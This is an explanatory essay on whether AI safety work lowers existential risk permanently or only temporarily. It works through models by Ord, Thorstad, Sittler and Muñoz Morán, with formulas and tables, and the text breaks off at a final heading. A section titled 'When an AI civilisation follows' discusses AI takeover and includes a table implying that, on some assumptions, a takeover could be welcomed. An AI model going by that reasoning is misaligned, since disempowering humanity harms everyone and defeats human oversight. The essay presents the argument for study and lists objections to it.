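# Does AI safety work lower the risk of catastrophe permanently or only for a time?

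## What does it mean for a reduction in risk to last?

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy intended to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of it aims to prevent an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) lists three forms this could take: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody can ever rebuild, and a dystopia with no way out.

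Part of the case for preventing such a catastrophe is that humanity's future could be very long. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Mammalian species typically last around a million years, and Ord estimates that the Earth will remain habitable for roughly a billion. Extinction this century would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing, so even a slight reduction in its probability looks enormously valuable.

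That reasoning overlooks the risk in later centuries. If each of them is as dangerous as this one, humanity will probably meet another catastrophe before long and is unlikely to survive for a billion years. The lives that safety work saves still count, but whether the work protects the far future or adds only a few centuries depends on what happens to the risk afterwards.

### How risk adds up over centuries

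The per-century risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given century, provided none has happened before. The cumulative risk is the chance of at least one over a longer period. "Survival" here means avoiding collapse and permanent dystopia as well as extinction. The chance of surviving several centuries is the product of the chances of surviving each one, and the cumulative risk is 1 minus that product. At a per-century risk of 1%, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving one century, about 98% for two, about 90% for ten, and about 37% for 100.

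The table gives the chance of survival when the per-century risk never changes.

| Per-century risk | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | about 1 in 5 billion | effectively nil |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | effectively nil |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

The top row is close to what some researchers believe about the present. Ord puts the risk by 2100 at one in six. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the case for reducing existential risk, takes 20% as a typical pessimist's figure in *High risk, low reward*. These are judgements that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions. Still, anyone who holds such a view and expects the risk to stay that high must accept that humanity will very likely be gone within a couple of thousand years.

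Confusing per-century risk with cumulative risk makes hard tasks look easy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if the Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives over the next billion years, then cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that this holds only for cumulative risk over the whole billion years. If risk is constant, it must fall to one or two in a million per century to give humanity even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, so a tiny cut in cumulative risk requires a very large cut in per-century risk. But this objection assumes constant risk. If there is a fair chance that risk will fall to almost nothing for other reasons, a small cut this century lowers cumulative risk by a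 comparable amount.

Background risk is the existential risk from every source that a given piece of work does not address. For work on AI, this includes the risk from engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Thorstad illustrates its effect with an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost of saving a year of human life by spending $250 billion on biosecurity. Their most favourable model put the cost between 12.5 cents and $5. Thorstad kept their assumptions about population and biological danger, set the total risk from all sources at 20% a century, and got $50 to $200. The cost rose because the people saved by the programme had less time ahead of them, even though the programme was just as effective at reducing biological risk.

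### Two senses of "lasting"

Suppose a group of governments signs a treaty that makes some dangerous technology safer, and the treaty holds for 300 years. The risk per century is lower during that time than it would otherwise have been. An action's persistence is how long it has this effect, and this is one thing people may mean when they say a reduction in risk lasts. Ord's candidates for high persistence include a better understanding of existential risk, institutions that investigate and manage it, and a general growth of prudence and patience.

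A reduction in risk can also last only a day and still have permanent consequences. Ord tells the story of the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American warships were dropping depth charges around it, and the crew had no radio contact and could not tell whether war had begun. The captain ordered his men to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. On any of the three other submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. But Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be aboard B-59, and he refused. His refusal did not make nuclear war less likely in 1963, since both sides kept their weapons, but if it prevented a full-scale nuclear war in 1962, the world still benefits from it today.

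How much a one-time reduction of this kind achieves depends on how high the risk is afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 10% this century and 0.01% in every later century, whatever anyone does now. Work that halves this century's risk and has no further effect would raise the chance that humanity survives the next 100,000 years from 81% to 86%.

Now suppose the risk is 10% in every century and someone halves it permanently, which is a far more impressive achievement. The chance of surviving 10,000 years rises from about 0.003% to 0.6%, and the chance of surviving 100,000 years is practically zero either way. The permanent reduction is worth having, because it roughly doubles humanity's expected survival time, from 9 centuries to 19. But it does not secure a long future, and the temporary reduction in the first case comes much closer to doing so.

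Whether a reduction in risk lasts therefore depends on more than how long the work behind it stays effective. A safety technique that becomes obsolete in ten years may have permanent results if it gets humanity past the worst of the danger. If the risk stays high, an institution that addresses only a small share of it may have no permanent effect, even if it works well for a thousand years.

### Dangers faced once and dangers that continue

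People crossing a minefield face a one-off risk. Its size depends on the number of mines and how carefully they tread, and it ends once they reach the other side. A family living beside a volcano faces a recurring risk. The chance of an eruption in any one year may be very small, but the total risk grows for as long as the family stays.

Bostrom drew this distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calling one-off risks "step risks" and recurring risks "state risks"; Ord prefers "transition risk" to "step risk". *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do good on the basis of evidence), says that a recurring risk gives us a general reason to hurry, because each year of exposure adds to the total. That presumption does not apply to a one-off risk, since crossing the minefield slowly adds nothing to the danger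 in itself and may well be wiser.

How long a protective measure has to work also depends on whether the risk is one-off or recurring. A map of the minefield needs to be right only once, but an alarm on the volcano protects the family only while somebody maintains it, unless they use the time to move away. So work against a one-off risk can succeed with low persistence, while work against a recurring risk needs either high persistence or some event that ends the exposure.

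A long enough series of one-off risks behaves like a recurring risk. *The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler, 2018) uses Bostrom's picture of invention as drawing balls from an urn, where most balls are harmless and a black one destroys the civilisation that draws it. Each draw is a one-off risk. But if humanity has to develop 500 dangerous technologies before it has made every major invention, and each carries an independent 1% risk, then the chance of surviving them all is below 1%. The EA Forum entry suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest example of a one-off risk, but developers probably won't stop after building one advanced system, so the risk from AI may recur.

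### Where the question came from

The idea that extinction is uniquely bad owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He guessed that most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. As The New York Review of Books recounts, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors of the first could still have the whole of humanity's future. His comparison shows how much is at stake in a single catastrophe, but not how long the survivors would last.

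The astronomer Carl Sagan gave a hopeful answer in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined civilisations on many planets discovering science and soon gaining the power to destroy themselves. Some limit what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. His phrase is now the name for the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level if humanity survives. In 2011, Parfit made the related claim that humanity is living through the "hinge of history", an especially influential time.

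Ord built *The Precipice* around the same idea and dated the start of the dangerous period to the first atomic bomb. In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, he compared this period to a walk along a narrow ledge, where humanity cannot simply step back and has to reach the other end. He calls the other end existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low".

The second half of that phrase is a strict requirement. A steady risk of 1% per century would not meet it, since humanity would last on average only another 100 centuries, 5% of the time it has survived so far. But if the risk is 1% in the first century and then shrinks by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is slightly above 90%. *What is existential security*, a commentary on these passages, adds that a constant risk would also meet the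 requirement if it were small enough. At one in 100 trillion per year, the total risk over the next trillion years is about 1%.

Ord therefore argues that humanity has to both preserve its potential, by dealing with the immediate dangers, and protect it, by putting lasting safeguards in place. He thinks people can work on both at the same time.

The mathematics is older than the book. Ord had written an unpublished paper, "Modelling Risk Reduction", which Sittler (who has also published as Sittler-Adamczewski) extended in a 2018 manuscript. Sittler separated two questions: whether an action lowers the risk for one century or for all of them, and whether the risk stays constant or changes over time. If the risk is constant, halving it for this century alone adds half a century to humanity's expected lifespan, whatever the initial risk. If the risk is instead 10% a century for the next thousand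 years and 0.1% a century after that, the same halving adds about 19.5 centuries.

Thorstad then used this mathematics to challenge the conclusion that many readers had drawn from Ord. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that the more dangerous we believe the world is, the weaker the case that reducing the risk has astronomical value, unless we also accept the time of perils hypothesis.

### Common ground and open disputes

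The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Thorstad takes his basic model from Ord. Both accept that a risk that stays high rules out a very long future, and Ord describes the present level of risk as unsustainable. Thorstad grants that if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low, reducing the risk today could be as valuable as its defenders claim.

Ord and Thorstad disagree about whether the risk will fall. Ord thinks there may be a limited number of new man-made dangers, so that humanity will eventually have faced them all. Thorstad replies that pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and that by this reasoning the risk should rise as technology becomes more powerful. Sittler points out that if a few causes produce most of the risk, a humanity that has survived a thousand centuries has almost certainly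 dealt with them, and its later risk is low. Its survival would be little evidence of later safety if inventions kept creating new dangers.

A second disagreement is about how long anyone's influence can last. Ord believes that institutions and habits of prudence established now could reduce risk over many periods. Thorstad thinks an institution could plausibly do so for several centuries, but doubts that it or its successors would still be doing so after millions of years. If Thorstad is right, work done today would have to achieve a permanent result mostly in the other way, by getting humanity through a dangerous period that then ends for other reasons.

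It is also unclear how confident anyone should be about such distant events. The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in 2013 that it would be overconfident to put the chance of humanity surviving for a billion years below 1%. Sittler points out that a billion years is ten million centuries, and that humanity would have to survive every one of them. A much lower figure then does not seem overconfident, at least to someone who expects each century to bring some independent risk.

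Thorstad mentions only in a footnote the argument that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period known as the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. He sets the argument aside as too difficult to settle in one paper.

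## What is a reduction worth if risk stays high afterwards?

If every future century is as dangerous as this one, preventing a catastrophe now would still give humanity more time. We can calculate how much with a little algebra from Ord's basic model, which Thorstad calls the Simple Model in *High risk, low reward*.

### The Simple Model

The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that the per-century risk, r, never changes. It also assumes that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

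Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, so this century adds (1 − r)v to the expected value of the future (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability). The next century counts only if humanity survives both, so it adds (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>v, and so on without end:

V = (1 − r)v + (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>v + (1 − r)<sup>3</sup>v + …

Multiplying both sides by 1 − r turns each term into the next one, so (1 − r)V is the same sum without its first term. Subtracting it from V leaves rV = (1 − r)v, so V = v(1 − r)/r. The whole future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one, if the risk is 20%, and 999v if it is 0.1%.

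Suppose safety work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in every later century unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus V for everything after it, which comes to v/r. So the work is worth fr × v/r = fv.

The size of the risk cancels out, which is why Sittler's figure of half a century for halving the risk did not depend on it. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50v, so both gains equal 0.5v. Harris explains in a summary of Thorstad's paper that when the risk is high, the future we save is probably short, and when it is low, there is little risk to remove. The risk cancels only because r is both the risk now and the risk later, so the result fails if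 the risk falls after this century.

The result also means that eliminating this century's risk completely would gain only v. Thorstad points out that cutting the risk by a trillionth would then be worth a trillionth of a century, and that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán counts one year of the present world as roughly 8 billion people enjoying 0.85 of a healthy year each. A century at that rate is 680 billion healthy years, and a trillionth of it is about eight months of one person's life. But a cut of one part in 10,000 would be worth 68 million healthy years, so work can be extremely valuable even if its value falls far short of "astronomical".

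Removing one percentage point of risk is worth less when the risk is higher. Thorstad also calculates the gain from equal percentage-point reductions, which may be a fairer comparison because halving a 20% risk is probably harder than halving a 2% risk. If f now stands for the absolute reduction in risk, the gain is f × v/r. Removing one percentage point is then worth 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%.

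The better version depends on how hard it is to remove each further point of risk. Muñoz Morán keeps to proportional cuts because they build in diminishing returns, which he considers realistic. A high risk could still make the work more cost-effective if it means that people have neglected cheap precautions, since the same money would then achieve a larger f. But that argument is about costs and has to be made separately.

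### Making the cut last longer

The ceiling of v applies to work that protects a single century, but some laws or institutions might last longer. Suppose a measure cuts the risk from 20% to 10% for some number of centuries, after which the risk returns to 20%.

A world with a 10% risk per century forever is worth 9v, and one with a 20% risk is worth 4v, so permanently halving the risk from 20% to 10% gains 5v. A temporary halving gains less, because humanity may still be around when the protection ends and would then lose the 5v advantage. The chance of surviving P centuries at 10% risk is 0.9<sup>P</sup>, so protection that lasts P centuries gains 5v × (1 − 0.9<sup>P</sup>). That is about 0.5v for one century, 2.0v for five, 3.3v for ten and 4.4v for twenty.

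Ten centuries of protection thus provide about two thirds of the value of permanent protection. Protection in later centuries adds only the remaining third because humanity, at a risk of 10% a century, will probably not survive that long.

For permanent cuts of any size, the gain is the value of a world with risk (1 − f)r minus the value of a world with risk r. This works out as

v/((1 − f)r) − v/r = (f/(1 − f)) × (v/r).

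If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 18%, is worth five ninths of the value of one century. That is only slightly more than the value of halving the risk for one century and then letting it return to 20%. Permanently cutting the risk by 90%, to 2%, would be an extraordinary feat and is worth 45 times the value of one century.

The formula has no upper limit, however, because 1 − f shrinks towards zero as the cut approaches 100%. A 99% cut brings the risk down from 20% to 0.2% and is worth 495v. A 99.99% cut brings it down to 0.002% and is worth almost 50,000v. Nearly all the value comes from removing the last small part of the risk. Going from 2% to 0.2% adds ten times as much value as going from 20% to 2%.

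The size of a risk reduction matters more than its duration. Removing all risk for ten centuries gains 10v, twice as much as halving it forever. A permanent reduction is worth as much as a very long future only if it brings the risk close to zero.

These calculations assume that r is known, but nobody knows it. Uncertainty about r doesn't affect the value of a proportional cut that lasts one century, which is fv at any level of risk, but it greatly affects the value of a permanent cut. Someone who thinks risk is equally likely to be a constant 20% or a constant 0.1% should value a permanent halving at about 500v, the average of 5v and 1,000v. Nearly all of that value comes from the possibility that the world is already fairly safe.

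### If later centuries are worth more

Thorstad lets the value of a century grow over time, because future centuries might hold more people, living longer and better lives. He tries linear, quadratic and cubic growth. The Nth century is worth Nv under linear growth and N<sup>2</sup>v under quadratic growth. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r in the linear case and fv(2 − r)/r<sup>2</sup> in the quadratic one. The table shows the value of cutting the risk by a tenth for this century only.

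| Per-century risk | No growth | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v | 60.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v | 73,505v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v | about 75 million v |
| 0.02% | 0.1v | 500v | about 5 million v | about 75 billion v |

Growth raises every figure, but far more when the risk is low. Even with quadratic growth, the cut is worth less than five present-day centuries at 20% risk, and about 11,000 times that value at 0.2% risk. Faster growth puts more of the future's value in distant centuries, which people are unlikely to reach if the risk is high.

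Cubic growth comes from the philosopher Christian Tarsney's scenario in which humanity spreads through space in all directions at a fixed speed, so the volume it has settled grows with the cube of time. Thorstad doubts that this would go on for long. Leading demographic models project a shrinking population, and a spacefaring civilisation would have to be single-minded about expansion to set out in every direction at once. The expansion would also have to start soon, because if risk is high, humanity probably won't survive long enough for a late one.

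Exponential growth is an exception to this pattern. If value rises by 20% each century and the risk is 10% each century, the expected value of the future is infinite, because growth adds more than the risk takes away. Thorstad replies that no such growth can continue indefinitely. Income per head growing at 2.1% a year would pass 10<sup>100</sup> dollars within 110 centuries, and people who are a million times richer are not a million times better off. This is a convincing argument against endless growth, but it doesn't rule out a burst of growth that multiplies the value of human life many times and then stops.

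### Measuring persistence in years

Muñoz Morán's model includes a burst of that kind. He divides the future into years, because a model whose smallest unit is a century can't show AI developments within a decade, and he lets both the risk and the value vary from year to year. The expected value of the future is the sum, over all years, of each year's value multiplied by the chance of surviving that far. An action cuts the risk by a fraction f for P years, and it is worth the sum with the action minus the sum without it.

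He combines five paths for value with four for risk, which makes 20 scenarios. Value may stay constant or grow linearly, quadratically, cubically or logistically (it rises fast, then levels off). Risk may stay constant, fall once after a time of perils, fall after each of two dangerous periods (which he calls great filters), or decay gradually towards a floor.

The table gives some of his results for a measure that lowers the risk by 0.01% of its original level, when the risk is constant at about 20% a century. The unit is one year of the world as it is now.

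| How value develops | Lasts 1 year | Lasts 5 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| Cubic growth | 0.07 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 98 |
| Fast growth up to a ceiling | 36 | 180 | 1,800 | 32,000 |

If value stays constant over time, a measure that lasts 50 years is worth nearly 50 times as much as one that lasts one year. Extending it from 50 years to 2,000 multiplies its worth by only nine. Muñoz Morán concludes that making a measure last longer is most valuable when it would otherwise be short-lived.

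He also suspects that reductions in risk rarely last more than 50 years. A shield in space against asteroids might work for thousands of years, but a law restricting the computing power available for AI might be repealed after the next election. Political and technological change makes most measures less effective, and somebody else would probably have done something similar eventually. If a safeguard works for ten years but another group would have introduced the same one after five, it is not obvious how many of those years its inventors should get credit for. He offers the 50-year limit as a hypothesis and gives no data for it.

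The value depends much more on the assumed growth than on the persistence. Moving along the top row from five years to 2,000 multiplies the value by about 90, whereas moving down the five-year column multiplies it by about 360,000. The bottom row also limits Thorstad's conclusion that a high constant risk rules out astronomical value. If value explodes soon enough, humanity can enjoy much of it before a catastrophe happens. Muñoz Morán mentions settings in which the explosion comes after a few decades, perhaps because of transformative AI. The size of the result then depends on how high he sets the ceiling, and there is no evidence on which to base that choice.

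Combining growth with a time of perils widens the range further. A five-year measure is worth about 0.009 years if value is constant and 54,600 years if it grows cubically. The second figure is about six million times the first by his table, though his text gives 11 million. A second great filter lowers the value of most measures by a little under a fifth, but it raises the value of a measure that lasts 2,000 years, presumably because that measure is still working when the second filter arrives.

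In all 20 scenarios the value is finite, even if the universe lasts forever, because the yearly risk never falls to zero and the value never grows exponentially without a ceiling. The chance of surviving to each further year therefore shrinks by at least a fixed proportion, and growth eventually becomes too slow to make up for it.

A reader of the EA Forum version objected to the risk the model assumes after the time of perils. The default is 1 in 10,000 a year, which gives humanity only about a 10<sup>−43</sup> chance of lasting another million years, so the model nearly rules out a very long future by assumption. Muñoz Morán answered that the same setting means a 99% chance of surviving each century, and agreed that nobody should anchor on his defaults. He also notes that the model leaves out partial catastrophes, futures worse than nothing and any formal treatment of uncertainty. Because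 there is so little data to fit the model to, he advises against putting much trust in any particular number.

### When an AI civilisation follows

Muñoz Morán drops most of the Simple Model's assumptions but keeps the one that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. This assumption fits an AI takeover less well than it fits a virus that kills everybody and leaves the Earth to the animals. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of its own.

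If so, preventing a takeover mainly changes who runs the future, and its long-run value depends on whether the AI civilisation would be worse than ours. MacAskill suspects that most readers think it would be. But he sees no strong reason for them to be confident about that if they refuse to judge whether a century of American dominance would lead to a better future than a century of Chinese dominance.

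Thorstad sets non-extinction catastrophes aside in a footnote, saying that they would not make reducing the risk more important. He is clearly right in one case, where the chance of an AI takeover is the same in every century forever and an AI civilisation would be worth the same whenever it began. A takeover is then bound to happen eventually, and preventing one this century only postpones it. The value of the AI civilisation is the same with or without the postponement, so it cancels out of the comparison. The gain is the extra time under human control, which is again worth fv, however good or bad the AI civilisation would be.

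The result is very different if a takeover can happen only in this century. In the table, which uses invented numbers, some piece of work lowers the chance of a takeover by ten percentage points. If humans stay in control, they later face an extinction risk of either 20% a century, which makes their future worth 5v, or 0.1% a century, which makes it worth 1,000v. The gain is a tenth of the difference in value between the human future and the future that would have followed a takeover.

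| What follows a takeover | Its total value | Gain if later human risk is 20% | Gain if later human risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.5v | 100v |
| AI civilisation half as good as ours, lasting 2 centuries | 1v | 0.4v | 99.9v |
| 1% as good, lasting 1,000 centuries | 10v | −0.5v | 99v |
| Half as good, lasting 1,000 centuries | 500v | −49.5v | 50v |
| As bad as ours is good, lasting 1,000 centuries | −1,000v | 100.5v | 200v |

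In the column for a dangerous human future, the value of preventing an AI takeover becomes negative. An AI civilisation only 1% as good as ours would produce more value in total because it would last 200 times as long. By this arithmetic, someone who expects humans to remain in great danger and AI systems to be durable and moderately happy ought to welcome a takeover.

There are three possible objections to that conclusion. An AI civilisation might contain nothing of value, for instance because its members had no experiences, in which case the first row applies. Whatever made it so durable might protect a human civilisation equally well. Or it might be a mistake to add up value without regard to who enjoys it and how they came by it, since a takeover would wrong the people it killed or disempowered even if their successors flourished. Each of these is a substantive claim, and the Simple Model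 leaves them all out by using a zero.

The last row assumes that the AI civilisation would be both terrible and long-lasting. Preventing it is then worth 100 centuries, even to someone who expects humanity to last only five. Thorstad's conclusion that a high later risk keeps the value modest does not hold in this case, because the AI civilisation would last much longer than the human future that the work saves.

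### Replacement by other species or by aliens

If humans went extinct, another civilisation might eventually take our place. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50% chance that another species would develop a technological civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years that the Earth will remain habitable. If none did, or if all life on Earth died out, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos.

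If both chances are 50%, the region has a 25% chance of staying empty, since that requires both events not to happen. If the replacements would on average be as good as humanity, preventing extinction is then worth about 75% less than it first appears. MacAskill gives that figure as an example. Forethought's footnoted edition of the essay adds that the chance of another species taking over may be lower, because the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability.

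This discount applies only if humanity, once saved, would survive for a very long time. At a constant risk of 20% a century, humans would be gone within a few thousand years, and a successor species would have its hundreds of millions of years whether or not the work saved humanity first. The work would then gain a few more centuries of human existence, as in the Simple Model, and no discount would apply.

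*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates the share of the resources in space that others would eventually use if humanity never did. The best guess is 84%, and a more conservative calculation gives 64%. Both figures depend on evidential decision theory, a disputed theory that treats an act as evidence of what one's exact copies do elsewhere in a vast universe. Worlds with many civilisations tend to contain more of these copies, so they count for more in the decision, and in those worlds others would use the resources that humanity left. Under causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, the hypothesis that others would take most of the resources is largely wrong. The figures concern resources rather than value, and would be lower if resources decay before other civilisations reach them.

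If aliens would use the resources equally well, the same analysis implies that preventing extinction by nuclear war or engineered disease matters much less than ensuring that a civilisation spreading from Earth has good aims. An AI takeover differs because, as MacAskill notes, the AI civilisation would plausibly keep aliens out. How well aliens would use the resources then hardly matters, and the comparison is again between a future that humans direct and one that AI directs.

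## How far must risk fall after this century, and what besides AI could lower it?

Cutting the risk by a fraction f for one century is worth only fv if the risk never changes, but it could be worth far more if the risk later falls, as the time of perils hypothesis predicts. The difference depends on how far and how soon the risk falls.

### The time-of-perils formula

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad supposes that humanity faces a risk of r in each of N dangerous centuries, starting with this one. If it survives them all, the risk drops at once to r<sub>l</sub> and stays there. Under the Simple Model, the value of the future from that point on, V<sub>SAFE</sub>, is v(1 − r<sub>l</sub>)/r<sub>l</sub>, which is 999v if r<sub>l</sub> is 0.1%.

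Safety work that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Survivors gain the value of this century and whatever they can expect from the other dangerous ones, which comes to v[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>]/r. They also have a chance of (1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> of getting through those other centuries and reaching the safe future. Multiplying both gains by fr gives the value of the work:

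fv[1 − (1 − r)<sup>N</sup>] + f × r(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × V<sub>SAFE</sub>

One line of Thorstad's draft calls this the value of the whole world, but his appendix and the earlier working paper, Thorstad (2022), *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, correctly call it the value of the action. The part before the plus sign can never exceed fv, so any very large value has to come from the safe future.

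Suppose the risk is 20%, the work cuts it by a tenth, there are two dangerous centuries, and the later risk is 0.1%. This century's risk falls from 20% to 18%. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next century, so its chance of reaching safety rises from 64% to 65.6%. Those 1.6 percentage points are worth 0.016 × 999v, or 15.98v. The gain during the dangerous centuries adds 0.1v × 0.36, or about 0.04v, which brings the total to 16v. (Thorstad's text gives 160 centuries for this case, but his table has the correct figure.)

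The table shows the value of the same cut for other lengths of the dangerous period and other levels of later risk.

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts 50 centuries, humanity has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving it. The cut is then worth only 0.1v in every row, the same as if the risk never fell. A later risk of 1% lowers that value almost as much, since the cut is then worth only 1.6v even if the dangerous period lasts just two centuries.

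*High risk, low reward* compares two people who both have a 20% chance of dying each day. One faces this danger for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so it makes sense for her to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he should try to enjoy the time he has left.

A rough version of the formula is easier to use. When the later risk is small, the work is worth about

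fv × (r/r<sub>l</sub>) × (1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup>.

The ratio r/r<sub>l</sub> measures how far risk falls. If risk drops from 20% to 0.1%, the ratio is 200, and 0.1v × 200 × 0.8 again gives 16v.

There is no agreed threshold for "astronomical" value, but we can calculate how far risk must fall for AI safety work to reach a given value. If risk is 20% in each of two dangerous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth one present-day century if the risk later falls 12.5-fold, to 1.6%. The same cut is worth 100 present-day centuries if the risk falls 1,250-fold, to 0.016%, and a million if it falls to about 1 in 60 million per century. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities report cites a guess by the researcher Carl Shulman that the long-run risk is one in a million per century, which would make the cut worth about 16,000 present-day centuries.

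The formula also limits Thorstad's claim that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk. If we hold the later risk fixed, r(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> is largest when r equals 1/N. A proportional cut therefore becomes more valuable as the present risk rises to 50% if there are two dangerous centuries, but only until the risk reaches 2% if there are 50. Someone who thinks the danger is severe but brief has a better case for safety work than someone who thinks it is mild, provided they agree about what comes afterwards.

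### More than one dangerous period

Danger might also return after humanity has escaped it once. Muñoz Morán's Rethink Priorities report treats the time of perils as the case with a single dangerous period, or "great filter", but also allows for several, with low risk in between. He suggests that if AI is the first, later ones might include escaping a dying sun or meeting powerful and unfriendly aliens.

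A second filter would remove only part of the cut's value. If the dangerous period in the worked example ends, and a hundred centuries at a risk of 0.1% are followed by two more at 20% before the risk falls for good, the cut is worth 10.8v rather than the 16v it would be worth without a second filter. If the second filter comes after a thousand safe centuries instead, the cut is worth 13.9v, because humanity will already have had most of the future it could expect without that filter.

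Filters that keep recurring reduce the value of the cut far more. If two centuries in every hundred carry a 20% risk each, forever, the cut is worth 3.6v. Removing all risk from the calm centuries would raise that only to 4.5v, because humanity has a 64% chance of surviving each two-century filter. A fall in risk that lasts thousands of years can therefore be too brief to give humanity a very long future.

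### Economic growth

Apart from aligned AI, the best-developed reason to expect risk to fall comes from economics. Some economists think that pollution rises as a poor country grows and declines once the country is rich, a pattern called the environmental Kuznets curve. People who already have plenty gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose from a ruined environment, so they give up some consumption to protect it.

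Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, applies this reasoning to existential risk. His model divides the workforce in two. Some workers produce consumer goods, and the others produce safety, which might mean vaccines or systems for detecting dangerous accidents. With t standing for the date, the two outputs are

C<sub>t</sub> = A<sub>t</sub><sup>α</sup>L<sub>ct</sub> and H<sub>t</sub> = B<sub>t</sub><sup>α</sup>L<sub>ht</sub>.

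C is consumption and H is safety. A and B are the levels of technology in the two sectors, L<sub>c</sub> and L<sub>h</sub> are the numbers of workers, and α determines how much technology adds to output. The risk at any time is

δ<sub>t</sub> = δC<sub>t</sub><sup>ε</sup>H<sub>t</sub><sup>−β</sup>,

where δ, ε and β are constants. A larger ε means that consumption creates more danger, and a larger β means that safety spending removes more of it.

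As an illustration, if ε and β are both 1 and the two sectors have equally good technology, the risk depends only on the number of consumption workers per safety worker. If 1% of the workforce produces safety, that ratio is 99 to 1. Raising the share to 50% makes the ratio 1 to 1, which cuts the risk 99-fold. Raising the share again to 90% would cut the risk only another ninefold and would reduce the remaining consumption by four fifths. For larger cuts in risk, safety technology has to improve faster than consumption technology.

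A poor society has good reason to keep nearly everyone producing consumer goods, even if that raises the risk. As it gets richer, extra goods add less to people's lives, while survival becomes more valuable because people have better lives to preserve. Aschenbrenner shows that if society allocates its workers in the best way, the risk may rise for several centuries and then fall exponentially towards zero. This requires that the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough and that consumption does not raise the risk much faster than safety spending lowers it. If these conditions fail, it may be impossible to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

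There is some evidence that people spend more on safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites a large rise in health care's share of spending, which the economist Charles Jones documented in 2016, and a sharp increase in research spending on alternative energy. But health spending is weak evidence of what governments will do about extinction risk, because patients who pay for treatment get most of the benefit themselves, while protection against extinction benefits everyone, including those who pay nothing.

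Thorstad considers this probably the best argument for the time of perils, but he has two main objections. The first is that most pessimists fear AI systems beyond human control and engineered diseases, and those dangers grow with technology, not with consumption. Replacing consumption with technology in the risk equation would not be enough, because technology also helps to produce safety, and the proofs do not cover that case.

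Some safety technology is also dangerous. To stop a large asteroid, humanity would need equipment to deflect it, not just more workers, and the same equipment could steer an asteroid towards the Earth. Ord thinks developing it now would be a mistake.

Thorstad's other objection is that societies do not allocate their resources in the best way. A country that protects against a global catastrophe pays the whole cost but receives only part of the benefit, so each country would prefer to leave the job to others. Politicians also have to win the next election, and most of the people who would benefit have not been born. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an EA Forum discussion of the 2020 paper, cites a similar complaint from Shulman, who thinks the model wrongly treats policy as a single decision by all of humanity.

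### A later version of the growth model

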